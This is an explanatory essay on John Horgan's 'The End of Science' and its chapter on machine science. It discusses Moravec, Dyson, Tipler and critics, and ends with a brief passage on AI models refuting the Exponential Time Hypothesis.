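# John Horgan's The End of Science (1996) and its chapter on machine science

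## What does The End of Science claim?

In *The End of Science* (1996), the American science journalist John Horgan argues that scientists have already made the great discoveries about nature. He expects researchers to keep working, but only to fill in details, apply existing knowledge, or speculate about matters that no experiment can settle. His thesis is about pure science, meaning research done to understand nature for its own sake, and not about technology or medicine. Horgan applies it to one field after another and finishes with machine science, the search for knowledge by intelligent machines instead of humans.

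Horgan studied English and then journalism at Columbia University and was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 to 1997. According to *About John Horgan* on his website, the magazine fired him in a dispute over *The End of Science*. The book had become a bestseller, with translations into 13 languages, and a new edition followed in 2015. Horgan has taught at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey since 2005.

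### Origin and form

When Horgan started writing about science in the early 1980s, some physicists expected to complete their subject soon. The cosmologist Stephen Hawking suggested in 1981 that a "theory of everything" might arrive by the end of the century. It would join quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the smallest scales, to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Horgan recalled in *The End of Physics?* (2025) that Hawking hoped it would also explain why anything exists. Others were gloomier. The organisers of a Nobel Conference at a Minnesota college called their meeting "The End of Science?", and the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow, in *The Death of Science!?* (1990), warned the audience that science was in real danger of ending.

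Horgan took it for granted that science was open-ended until the summer of 1989, when an interview with the British physicist Roger Penrose gave him his first doubts. He describes the interview in the introduction to *The End of Science* (1997 paperback). Penrose had just written *The Emperor's New Mind*, in which he sketched a unified theory of physics that might also account for consciousness. Horgan asked whether scientists would one day find the answer and so end their search. Penrose did not think they were near it. But he noticed that his words implied there was an answer, and added that this was perhaps too pessimistic, because a world with all its mysteries solved would be boring.

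Horgan first tried out the idea in a December 1992 essay for *Scientific American*, but rejected it there. The physicist Frank Wilczek had offered him a comparison with chess, whose rules may be few but allow a practically infinite number of games once players know them. Horgan later pointed out in *The Beginning of The Ends of Science*, on the Scientific American site, that this comparison shows only that applied science can continue, since someone who has learned the rules can play forever but has no more rules to find. He proposed a book called *The Ends of Science*. The plural referred to both the goals of science and the several ways in which it might stop. His editor's draft cover used the singular by mistake, and the two agreed that the singular was more dramatic.

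The book has ten chapters and an epilogue. The table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Powell's starts with "The End of Progress" and continues through philosophy, physics, cosmology, evolutionary biology, social science, neuroscience, "chaoplexity" (Horgan's word for the study of chaos and complexity), "limitology" (the study of the limits of science) and machine science. Each chapter consists largely of interviews with well-known scientists and philosophers. The McGill physicist Shaun Lovejoy put the number of interviews at 41 in *The end of science... or of an epoch?* (1997). Horgan first planned to let readers judge between the speakers, but then decided to argue his own case. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder observed in her *Book review* on the blog Backreaction (2018) that he reaches the same conclusion in every field.

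Much of Horgan's case consists of scientists' own statements, which he told the podcast publisher Flux (2026) was one reason the book enraged them. The biologist Richard Dawkins had written that life was no longer a mystery because Darwin had solved it. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Horgan quoted in *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, had said of the age of discovering fundamental laws that "that day will never come again". Such remarks show that the idea was respectable among experts, but not that it was right. The scientists Horgan cited also disagreed with one another, and the Publishers Weekly reviewer of *The End of Science* found them sharply divided. Some also objected to how he used them. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in particle physics, called the thesis "ridiculous", as Horgan reported in *Murray Gell-Mann and "The End of Science"* (2026).

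### The argument from past success

Horgan's fullest short statement of the argument is *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997), an essay for the website Edge that draws on the afterword to the paperback. It first lists what scientists have already discovered. Physicists have shown that all matter consists of a few kinds of particle governed by a few basic forces. Cosmologists have traced the universe back to a big bang, about 15 billion years ago by the estimates of the time. Biologists have explained the variety of living things by natural selection and have found that DNA carries heredity. Horgan calls this a map of physical reality and a narrative of how we came to be, though he admits that the narrative gives few details.

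He then claims that the map is essentially true and will therefore last. In *The end of science* (1996), an essay adapted from the book, Horgan guessed that the basic story would be as sound in a thousand years as it is today "because it is true." The German writer Oswald Spengler had predicted in 1918 that science would decline as part of a cycle, which left room for a revival. Horgan thought Spengler too optimistic, because scientists can discover things like the periodic table or the expansion of the universe only once.

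This step depends on scientific realism, the view that scientists discover truths about the world rather than invent them. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had described the history of science as a series of revolutions in which one paradigm, or framework of thought, replaces another. A reader of Kuhn may well suppose that today's framework will be replaced too. The science writer George Johnson expressed a similar view in *Fire in the Mind*, writing that science could also be seen as "a man-made edifice that is historical, not timeless". Horgan discussed the book in *When Naïve Realism Collides with Postmodernism*, on the Scientific American site. He grants that if atoms and galaxies were inventions, science could go on forever, as art does, but he denies that they are. Particle physics still rests on quantum mechanics, and modern genetics strengthened Darwin's theory rather than overturning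 it.

Realism isn't enough for Horgan's argument, because even if the map is true and later scientists never have to throw it out, they could still find that something very large is missing from it. To rule this out, Horgan sorts the questions that remain. He says the answerable ones mostly concern details, such as whether our ancestors began to walk upright three million or four million years ago, while the deep ones are out of reach. The origin of the universe is too distant in space and time for anyone to learn what, if anything, preceded it. Nor can anyone work out how probable the universe or life was, because there is one universe and one known history of life, and statistics needs more than one data point. The most fundamental question he considers out of reach is why there is something rather than nothing. He therefore expects pure science to bring "incremental returns" and no more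 revolutions.

The argument depends mostly on this sorting of questions, which is also its least secure part. Horgan supports it with examples but has no proof that a question cannot be both deep and answerable. He names two possible exceptions himself. They are life elsewhere, whose discovery he says would be among the most thrilling in the history of science, and the human mind, which he calls by far the most open frontier. He predicts no breakthrough on either. A spaceship travelling at a million miles an hour would take 3,000 years to reach the nearest star, and he expects neuroscientists to match brain processes to mental functions in ever finer detail without ever explaining how matter gives rise to a mind. Horgan presents these claims as forecasts, and in the book he writes of a "possibility", even a "probability", that the era of great discovery is over.

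Horgan conceded in the Edge essay that he should have defined "fundamental" in the book, and proposed that a fact or theory is fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. Quantum mechanics and general relativity hold, as far as anyone knows, throughout the universe and its whole history. Biological theories rank lower because they apply to one planet over the past 3.5 billion years, although Horgan thinks they may mean more to us because they concern ourselves. He does not apply this measure consistently when judging which discoveries are great. In the same essay he treats the double helix, the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in 1953, as ordinary science because it required no significant change to evolutionary theory. Yet *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science* (2026) lists DNA-based genetics among the greatest hits that scientists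 will never top. If the double helix was ordinary science, very little in the history of science was a revolution, and a long wait for the next one would not be unusual. If it was a great discovery, scientists can make great discoveries while filling in an accepted framework.

### The limits of science

Horgan also lists several limits on research, which readers easily confuse with this argument. He calls past success "by far the greatest barrier" and says the limits make matters worse.

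Some of the limits come from physics and mathematics. Nothing can carry information faster than light, so we can never visit most of the universe. Quantum mechanics permanently limits how precisely we can know very small things. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so nobody can forecast it far ahead. In the book Horgan adds Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he takes to rule out a complete and consistent mathematical description of reality, although strictly the theorem is about formal systems of arithmetic. The cognitive limit is biological, because natural selection shaped human beings for breeding and not "for discovering deep truths of nature". The economic and political limits reflected the 1990s, when governments were cutting budgets for basic research after decades of growth. Horgan considered "stingy, know-nothing politicians"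 the most important outside threat, ahead of religious fundamentalists and animal-rights activists.

The argument from success is supposed to explain why few large truths remain within reach, while these limits are supposed to explain why the remaining large questions will stay open. Some limits are firmer than others, since a parliament can restore a budget but no one can change the speed of light. So showing that research slowed for lack of money does not refute Horgan's main argument, and Horgan cannot count a funding crisis as evidence that there is nothing left to discover.

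### Ironic science and the case of superstrings

Horgan thought that ambitious scientists would not be content with details, and that most of them would be left with ironic science, his name for speculation that may be interesting but cannot be tested and so never converges on the truth. He took the word "ironic" from literary critics, who use it for texts that have many meanings, none of them final. As a student he had read one interpretation after another of James Joyce's *Ulysses* and concluded that, because critics saw texts this way, their argument could never end. He turned to science because scientists could settle their disputes, and he accordingly defined a scientific question as one that people can answer, at least in principle, with a reasonable amount of time and resources.

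Horgan took his psychology of scientists from the critic Harold Bloom, who had written that modern poets live in the shadow of Shakespeare and Milton, and that the strong ones struggle free by misreading their predecessors. Horgan's strong scientists try to get beyond Darwin or quantum mechanics in the same way. But he writes in *How Harold Bloom, the Late Literary Critic, Helped Me Write The End of Science* that ironic science cannot produce "empirically verifiable surprises" that would force a change in the basic description of reality. He applied the label to Freudian psychoanalysis, Marxism, theories of many universes and the Gaia hypothesis, in which all life on Earth works together to keep itself going.

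His main example is superstring theory, for which he coined the term. Physicists who work on it propose that all particles and forces, and even space and time, arise from minute strings vibrating in ten or more dimensions. The strings would be about 10⁻³⁵ metres long, some twenty powers of ten smaller than a proton. (In the 1990s Horgan said that a string is to a proton as a proton is to the solar system, which overstates the gap by seven or eight powers of ten; his case does not need the exaggeration.)

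Physicists examine small things by colliding particles, and a particle can reveal nothing much smaller than its own wavelength, λ = h/p, where h is Planck's constant and p is the particle's momentum. To see something a thousand times smaller, they need a thousand times the momentum. In a ring-shaped accelerator with magnets of a given strength, the radius of the particles' path is proportional to their momentum, so the ring must also be a thousand times larger. To examine something the size of a string, the accelerator would have to be 1,000 light years around, by Horgan's figure. The solar system is about one light day around. Magnets as strong as those in today's largest collider would require a ring of a few thousand light years, so Horgan's figure is of the right order.

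No one will build such an accelerator, and Horgan concludes that no result can ever tell physicists whether strings exist. In his view, they can make the mathematics more elegant or more consistent but cannot find out that they are wrong, so he denies that the theory converges on truth. When he pressed Edward Witten, the leading string theorist, on this in 1991, Witten replied that "good wrong ideas are extremely scarce" and that none had ever rivalled the majesty of string theory. Horgan took Witten to mean that the theory was too beautiful to be wrong, which is a judgement of taste. Without the accelerator, physicists cannot observe strings directly, but they accepted atoms on indirect evidence decades before anyone could make an image of one. Horgan's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that no conceivable experiment could bear on the matter. He does make that claim, but the arithmetic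 alone does not establish it.

Horgan still sees value in ironic science. He says that at its best, like great art, it keeps people in awe of the universe.

### What the thesis leaves out

Horgan expects science to end without a complete explanation, leaving the origin of the universe, the origin of life and the nature of consciousness unexplained. He disagreed with Hawking, who expected physics to find one. Despite the book's title, Horgan does not claim that scientists will run out of work or know everything. In his account of how the book began, he says that science converges on the truth but will never deliver total truth, and that nothing could make him retract this.

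Horgan largely set applied science aside. He expected better materials, faster computers and perhaps longer lives, but doubted that any of these would change science's basic account of nature. Lasers and transistors confirmed quantum mechanics, just as genetic engineering confirmed the DNA-based account of heredity. In a lecture at McGill University, *The End of Science* (1997), he admitted that the book should have treated applied science more carefully, and said that technology is harder to predict because it involves more invention. By then he suspected that technology was nearing limits too, and pointed to fifty years of costly and unsuccessful work on fusion power. The book made one exception, which Horgan described thirty years later as "an ironic riff on the future of superintelligent machines". It takes up the final chapter, in which he turns to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the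 physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler. A machine would still be subject to the speed of light, but it need not share the limits of a brain that evolved to reproduce.

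## What did Moravec, Dyson and Tipler expect of intelligent machines?

Horgan calls the subject of his last chapter scientific theology, by which he means scientists' speculation about what intelligence becomes once it leaves the human body and about the purpose of the universe. In *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies*, a eulogy based partly on the book, he explains how the subject follows from his thesis. If human science is waning, anyone who hopes that the search for knowledge will go on must put their faith in machines, since only machines could overcome our physical and mental weaknesses and "our indifference". He counts such speculation as ironic science, or wishful thinking, because it concerns what the world might or should be eons from now. But he thinks it may clarify some old questions, such as whether knowledge has limits, whether suffering is necessary, and what we would do if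 we could do anything.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that intelligent machines would succeed human beings as their descendants, and he developed the forecast in articles during the 1990s. He started from the fact that early reasoning programs proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as college freshmen, yet robots with cameras and arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Our ancestors had to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection made them superb at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. A machine with all the abilities of a human mind would therefore need far more computing power than one that only reasons.

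Moravec based his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain on the retina, the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. Its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and robot vision software already did similar work. He calculated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to match the retina's results at the same speed. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, equated this with ten thousand supercomputers or a million personal computers of the day. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a personal computer would become a million times faster in forty years and match a brain in the 2030s.

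The weak step is scaling up from the retina, because it is specialised tissue and the rest of the brain may work differently. In 1993 Moravec predicted that the human-class robots of the 2030s would have three million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), less than his estimate for a brain, and a year later he raised the figure to thirty million. At the growth rate he assumed for computing power, however, a tenfold error moves the date by less than seven years. The software was the larger uncertainty. Moravec thought that conventional artificial intelligence had dealt with only about a millionth of the problem, and he expected roboticists to solve the rest by repeating the course of animal evolution. Robots of the 2000s would have the brainpower of a reptile. Later generations would learn from reward and punishment, then rehearse their actions in an internal simulation of the world,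 and finally, in the 2030s, reason about that simulation and design robots better than themselves.

In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) imagined how people could join the machines. Someone who lives through remote-controlled robot bodies connects their nerves directly to the equipment as they age. Eventually only the brain is left, alive in a vat. As it fails, electronic parts replace it bit by bit until none of the original remains, though the person's thoughts continue throughout. The mind is then a pattern that can move from one computer to another. Moravec doubted that it would stay human for long. It would need a simulated body to remain sane, and among purpose-built artificial intelligences it would be as clumsy as a deep-sea diver among dolphins. To make a living, it would have to replace one mental process after another with better programs, until it had become an artificial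 intelligence itself.

Moravec welcomed all this. In an interview preserved in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said that robots would not mean our extinction any more than a generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum disagreed and called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to a magazine profile in Elon University's collection.

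In the meantime, robot-run companies would pay taxes to support the rest of humanity in comfortable retirement, and anyone who wanted to grow beyond human limits would have to leave the Earth. In space, former humans and former companies, which Moravec called "Exes", would trade, merge and devour one another. They could redesign themselves but could not foresee all the results, so "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter." They would turn more and more matter into computers, until a "bubble of Mind" was expanding at nearly the speed of light. Moravec used the Bekenstein bound, a theoretical limit on information, to estimate how much they could store. He calculated that the matter of a single human body could hold 10⁴⁵ bits, while the whole human population and its surroundings would fit into 10²⁸ bits. The minds could reconstruct the human past from its traces and replay it so often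 that any given moment, including this one, would more likely be a replay than the original.

In Moravec's future, research is mostly a means of competing. Companies need new products to pay their taxes, and Exes need better ways of computing to keep their neighbours from absorbing them. The machines therefore have a strong motive for research, which Moravec expected to be "superhumanly systematic, industrious and speedy". But he also supposed that they would one day find the exact rules underlying matter and space. Most of what he describes after that is engineering, as the machines arrange particles, or space itself, into better computers. He had reasons to expect machines to do science faster than people, but he gave none for thinking they would always have new laws to discover.

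### Dyson's answer to a pointless universe

The British-born physicist Freeman Dyson worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had helped create the quantum theory of electromagnetism. He studied the far future in response to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) answered that nobody can calculate the distant future of the universe without including the effects of intelligence. He hoped to make the study of the end of the universe a respectable science "and not merely a branch of theology".

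Dyson considered a universe that expands forever. Its stars burn out within about 10¹⁴ years, everything grows colder, and any society has only a finite store of energy, which would run out if its members kept living at a constant rate. Dyson asked whether they could slow down so that the energy lasted forever and the number of their thoughts still had no limit. He had to assume that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain rather than its material, so that life could move from flesh into a computer, or into a cloud of charged dust like the one in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. He also assumed a scaling law, under which a copy of a creature that ran at half the original's temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. He admitted that no experiment could yet test this law.

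Let θ be the creature's temperature in kelvins (K), measured from absolute zero. The creature lives through u = f ∫ θ dt moments of consciousness, where f is set so that a creature at 300 K, roughly human body temperature, has one moment a second. It uses power m = kfQθ², where k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and Q is the amount of information the creature must process in each moment. Power depends on the square of the temperature because a colder creature thinks more slowly and also gives off less heat for each bit it processes.

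A human being at 300 K uses about 200 watts, so a one-second moment of thought takes 200 joules. At 3 K, thought would be a hundred times slower and power ten thousand times lower, so the same moment would last 100 seconds at 0.02 watts and take 2 joules. Cooling therefore reduces the energy each thought needs. If that energy falls quickly enough, an endless series of thoughts uses a finite total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds one.

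Waste heat prevents this simple plan from working. The most heat that a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, while the heat that the creature produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, it would produce more heat than it could radiate. By Dyson's formula, this minimum temperature is about 10⁻²¹ K for a society as complex as present-day humanity, with only the electrons in the Earth's biosphere to radiate from. A fixed minimum temperature means a fixed minimum power, so the energy eventually runs out.

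Dyson's way round the problem was hibernation. The society thinks in bursts and goes on radiating heat while it sleeps. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. When the universe is 256 times as old as it is now, the society has cooled from 300 K to 37.5 K and is awake one-eighth of the time. It thinks at 1/64 of its original average rate on 1/512 of the power. By then it has used exactly half of all the energy it will ever need, and the other half is enough for unlimited further thought. Dyson put the whole requirement, for a society as complex as ours, at 6 × 10³⁷ ergs, or what the Sun radiates in eight hours. (It is nearer four or five hours, but he was working in powers of ten.)

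A society that thinks forever may not keep making discoveries forever. With a finite amount of matter, it can build only a finite digital memory, so Dyson suggested storing information in continuous quantities such as the angle between two stars, which could be measured to more and more digits as the universe expanded. Such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time, far more slowly than the number of thoughts, and Dyson conceded that this would severely restrict how fast anyone could gain permanent new knowledge. His calculation also depends on physicists already knowing the relevant laws. The creatures in it would always have new events to observe, but they might never find a new law, just as Wilczek's chess players might never find a new rule.

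### Maximum diversity and the 1993 interview

Dyson hoped that the laws of physics would prove inexhaustible. In 1979 he cited Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms can answer every question in mathematics, and wished for something similar in physics. When Horgan interviewed him in Princeton in 1993, Dyson called mathematics "an inconsistent system" and thought it "sort of plausible" that physics would be inconsistent too. This was a slip, because Gödel showed that any such set of axioms is incomplete if it is consistent. Even the correct theorem would not support Dyson's hope, since a short and final list of physical laws could still have consequences that nobody can derive.

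When Horgan asked whether science could keep evolving forever, he did not claim to be certain, but said, "I hope so! It's the kind of world I'd like to live in." He allowed that those who predicted the end of physics might be right in the long run. If they were, he guessed, people would come to see physics much as we see Greek science, as "an interesting beginning" that missed the main point. The end of physics might then be the start of something else.

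Horgan had been drawn to Dyson by a passage in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) about the principle of maximum diversity. Dyson suggested that the laws of nature and the initial conditions make the universe as interesting as possible, so that life is possible "but not too easy". Whenever things grow dull, a new challenge turns up, such as an ice age, a plague or a computer. Horgan (2024), in *Freeman Dyson’s Disturbing Scientific Theology*, took this as a rejection of any final theory and as an answer to the problem of evil, which asks why a loving God would make so painful a world. In his reading, God makes life hard to keep it interesting. When Horgan finally raised the idea with him, Dyson grimaced and shrugged. "It's simply, to me, just a poetic fancy," he said.

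Horgan found the answer disingenuous, because Dyson had followed the principle throughout his career, moving from mathematics to quantum physics, nuclear engineering and arms control. But Dyson could follow the principle in his own work without believing that it governs the universe. "Poetic fancy" seems a fair description of it, because Dyson offered no measure of how interesting a universe is, and without one nobody could check whether ours is as interesting as possible.

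In the same book Dyson imagined mind spreading until it controlled the whole universe. He did not expect machines to replace living things soon, and he looked forward to chicken-sized, genetically engineered spacecraft that he called "astrochickens". He also did not think we could know what a universal mind would choose to do. He drew no clear line between such a mind and God, whom he described as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, Horgan compares Dyson's cosmic mind, a scientist that never runs out of things to learn, with the one imagined by the novelist Olaf Stapledon, an artist who creates universes.

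### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy belonging to empty space. The physicists Krauss and Starkman soon worked out what this would mean for Dyson's plan in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Such a universe is filled with faint radiation whose temperature never drops below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, by their figures. A society could stay colder than this only by using energy for refrigeration. The energy it needs for each thought therefore stops falling, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. This defeats Dyson's claim that the society could go on thinking forever, but on the schedule in his example it would take roughly 10⁹⁶ years to get that cold.

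The loss of evidence would come much sooner. Krauss and Starkman estimate that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies more than 5,000-fold. After a little over two trillion years, that light will be undetectable. Astronomers then, whether people or machines, will have less of the universe to study than we have.

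Krauss and Starkman also argued that Dyson's plan would fail in any expanding universe. Sleepers need an alarm clock, which uses energy and must eventually break down, with nobody awake to mend it. A finite system also has a finite number of possible states, so to keep computing anything new it must erase old memories. Erasing them gives off heat and leaves the system in a state of lower energy, until no lower state remains. After that it could only carry on an "eternal reshuffling of the same data", which they did not consider life.

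Dyson was delighted and said it is "much more fun to be contradicted than to be ignored". After two years of argument by email, *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (Dyson 2001) concluded that both sides were right about different kinds of life. A digital machine stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them, and it freezes once the temperature falls far below the gap. A dust cloud stores information in the positions and motions of its grains. It spreads out as it cools, and the number of states open to each grain rises with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so a cloud a hundred times wider has a thousand times as many states per grain. Dyson said he would choose the cloud over Moravec's computer every time. He suspected that if our brains are partly analog, a mind moved into a digital machine might lose some of its finer feelings.

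This answers the argument from finite states but not the one from acceleration. If the cosmological constant is constant, the temperature stops falling, and the cloud cannot usefully grow beyond the distance from which signals can still arrive. Krauss and Starkman put that distance at about 18 billion light years. Dyson's endless future therefore requires the acceleration to stop.

### Tipler's Omega Point

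Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, wanted the opposite kind of universe, one that stops expanding and collapses. He called its final state the Omega Point, a name that comes from the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. According to organism.earth's *Omega Point*, Teilhard believed that the universe was evolving towards a maximum of complexity and consciousness. Scaruffi, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, credits Tipler with giving the idea a mathematical form in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

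In Tipler's account, self-reproducing machines spread through the whole universe before its collapse is far advanced. Because the time left is finite, they must think faster and faster to have infinitely many thoughts. Dyson had examined this possibility in 1979 and ruled it out. He assumed that the universe shrinks evenly in all directions and that its background radiation grows hotter towards the end. Under these assumptions, a creature that sped up enough to have infinitely many thoughts would need infinite energy.

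Tipler's solution was an infinite supply of energy. If the universe collapses faster in one direction than in another, the radiation becomes hotter in some directions than in others. Machines could run on that temperature difference, much as a steam engine runs on the difference between its boiler and the cooler air outside. As the end approaches, the difference grows without limit, and so does the available energy. If the machines complete a million steps of computation each time the remaining time halves, they will complete infinitely many steps, because any stretch of time can be halved endlessly. To think as one mind, they would also have to steer the collapse so that signals could still cross the whole universe.

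Tipler expected this mind, given unlimited computation, to raise the dead. If 10⁴⁵ bits are enough to describe a human body completely, as Moravec also calculated, then the number of possible human beings is finite, though too large to write out. An unlimited computer could simulate them all, including everyone who has ever lived. In Scientific American, Horgan summarized the idea as a God-like machine that resurrects every creature in "a blissful cyber-paradise". Unlike Moravec's minds, Tipler's would not need clues to reconstruct the past. But if it created every possible person, it could not determine from the simulations alone which of them had really lived.

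The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's book for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He thought Tipler's imagination was no longer constrained by the ordinary discipline of science and philosophy. Yet part of the theory could be tested, because it requires the universe to collapse, and observations have gone against a collapse. By 1999 Krauss and Starkman judged the evidence "overwhelmingly" in favour of endless expansion, and a constant acceleration would rule out any collapse.

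Tipler replied that life would cause the collapse. In *The Physics of Christianity* (2007) he argued that future beings would power themselves by converting ordinary matter entirely into energy, and that doing this on a large enough scale would cancel the energy of empty space that is accelerating the universe's expansion. Gravity would then pull the universe back together. No one has observed the process he relies on, and his reply makes the collapse depend on the survival of intelligent life, which the theory was meant to establish. Dyson had once wondered about the reverse, whether engineers could break open a universe that was doomed to collapse, and wrote that he did not know.

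## Why did Horgan think that machine science would end too?

The cognitive limit on Horgan's list applies only to human brains, so better minds might continue where people have to stop. Horgan raised this possibility in the book's introduction. In his favourite version, people build intelligent machines that turn the whole cosmos into one information-processing network, and "all matter becomes mind." He then called the idea "wishful thinking" and not science. He held much the same view twelve years later. *The Singularity* (2008), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog, quoted him on the moment when artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence or merges with it. Horgan called this "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for it, "the rapture for nerds."

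### Limits that machines would share

Much of Horgan's general argument also applies to machines. If scientists have already found the basic laws of nature, no machine can discover them again, however clever. To see a superstring, a machine would need the same accelerator that we would, which is impossible to build, and light from distant galaxies would reach it no sooner than it reaches us.

By the 1990s, researchers had found that simple rules, run on a computer, can produce patterns that look random. Some hoped that more powerful computers would uncover similar rules behind earthquakes, stock prices and the weather. In his McGill lecture, Horgan argued that most of the disorder in these systems was real and would never reduce to simple rules. He granted that weather forecasts had improved, but credited satellites more than computer models. He also argued that more computing power would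 not remove the limit that chaos sets on forecasts.

This is a serious case against machine science, but it depends on Horgan's claim that the remaining deep questions are out of reach. A machine might devise an experiment that no human had thought of, and so show that one of those questions was answerable. In his last chapter, Horgan instead supposes that the machines overcome every obstacle and asks what they would do next.

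### The Question

Horgan considered what machines would want if they all merged into a single mind that controlled the universe. In Scientific American, he argued that power, freedom and love, which intelligent machines usually want in films, are social goals that would mean nothing to a mind with no one else around. He also found it hard to imagine such a mind "fussing over math or physics puzzles". He thought it would wonder where it came from, and so arrive at what he calls The Question, which is why there is something rather than nothing. Ten years after the book, in Discover's *The Final Frontier*, he still ranked this as the biggest mystery.

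In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) retold the story. The mind enjoys its power for "an eon or two" and then tries to solve The Question. It hits a wall that not even God could pass, because there is nothing on the other side, and goes "bonkers". In his interview with Flux, Horgan generalized that the more intelligent something becomes, the more its own existence will baffle it, until it is "astonished and appalled at its own improbability".

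In the 1990s Horgan argued that science could not explain why the universe exists because nobody can work out how probable it was from a single example. That reason is too weak for a mind without limits, which might somehow find a million other universes and calculate how common ours is among them. But it still would not know why any universe exists. A stronger reason is that every explanation has to start from something. If a physical law or a god produced the universe, one could still ask why that law or god exists. More intelligence does not obviously help with this. Some philosophers have answered that something may exist by necessity and so need no further cause, but no experiment could tell us whether they are right.

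The statistical argument is also a problem for the story's ending. If nobody can calculate the probability of a universe from one example, the machine cannot know that its own existence is improbable. It might be astonished to exist, but it would have no calculated probability to be appalled by.

### The drug trip of 1981

Horgan openly traces the picture to a drug trip in 1981. He says he doesn't have to imagine being such a machine because he remembers it. During the trip, he writes, "I became the all-powerful cosmic computer at the end of time."

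Horgan's epilogue, "The Terror of God", describes what he says could be called a mystical experience. He was lying on a lawn when he lost awareness of his surroundings and felt himself hurtling towards what he was sure was the ultimate secret of life. He became convinced that he was the only conscious being in the universe. For months afterwards he believed the secret of existence was that "God's fear of his own Godhood, and of his own potential death, underlies everything." He built a theory of creation on this, but he no longer defends it. He told Flux that he has never seen an explanation of God that makes sense to him, including his own, and that he regards the whole enterprise as ironic.

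An idea that came from a drug trip may still be true. But Horgan's claim that an insoluble problem would be maddening is about psychology, and his evidence for it is one person's experience. Animals fear death because natural selection favoured those that avoided it, and a machine built by engineers need not share that fear. (Moravec's machines might, since he expected them to compete and evolve.) Horgan mentions the novelist Stanislaw Lem, who suggested in *Solaris* that a superintelligence would be inscrutable to us. If Lem was right, nobody can predict that it would go mad.

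Most people who have thought about The Question have stayed sane, too. In his 1997 essay for Edge, Horgan expected humanity to remain in "a permanent state of wonder" before the mystery of existence. He thought this might not be so terrible, because wonder is a source of science, art and religion. He does not explain why the same mystery should destroy a machine.

One unanswerable question also doesn't prevent anyone from answering others. Darwin could explain the origin of species without knowing why anything exists. The cosmic mind would be left with only The Question only if it had already answered everything else worth asking, or had lost interest in the rest. Horgan assumes in this story that the other large discoveries will run out, so the story can't be evidence that they will.

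### Dyson and Deutsch on endless knowledge

Dyson wrote in *Infinite in All Directions* that for a cosmic mind there would "always be new things happening, new information coming in, new worlds to explore." Horgan quotes this alongside another possibility, from Iain Banks's novel *Excession* (1996), in which superintelligent spaceships invent a mathematical language and use it to explore an infinite number of imaginary worlds. Both futures seem more pleasant than madness, but neither contradicts Horgan's thesis, because new events and new mathematics are not new laws of nature.

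The physicist David Deutsch disagrees with Horgan more directly. By Horgan's account, Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that our superintelligent descendants can keep discovering profound truths forever, because knowledge has no bounds and every problem can be solved. Deutsch reasons that someone with the right knowledge could bring about anything the laws of nature do not forbid. That is a good reason to expect technology to keep improving for a very long time, but it is less clear that it covers The Question, which asks for an explanation rather than a way of doing something. Deutsch's optimism about every other deep question is still a real alternative to Horgan's view. Horgan answers "Well, yeah, maybe. Maybe not," and has no proof against it.

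Horgan is just as tentative about his own scenario. He calls it his best guess and adds, "I could be wrong. Like I said, I was tripping." He imagines a superintelligent cyborg jellyfish that drifts past a black hole one day and sees the answer to The Question. He doubts this will happen, but says he may just be clinging to a conviction.

### A machine discovery in mathematics

Machines now do their own research, so Horgan's critics can argue about more than the end of time. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind a large body of work in computer science.

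The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods that needed about 1.307ⁿ steps, but this is still exponential. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm that needed 2^√n steps would refute it. With 100 variables, that algorithm would take about a thousand steps, while trying every choice could take more than 10³⁰.

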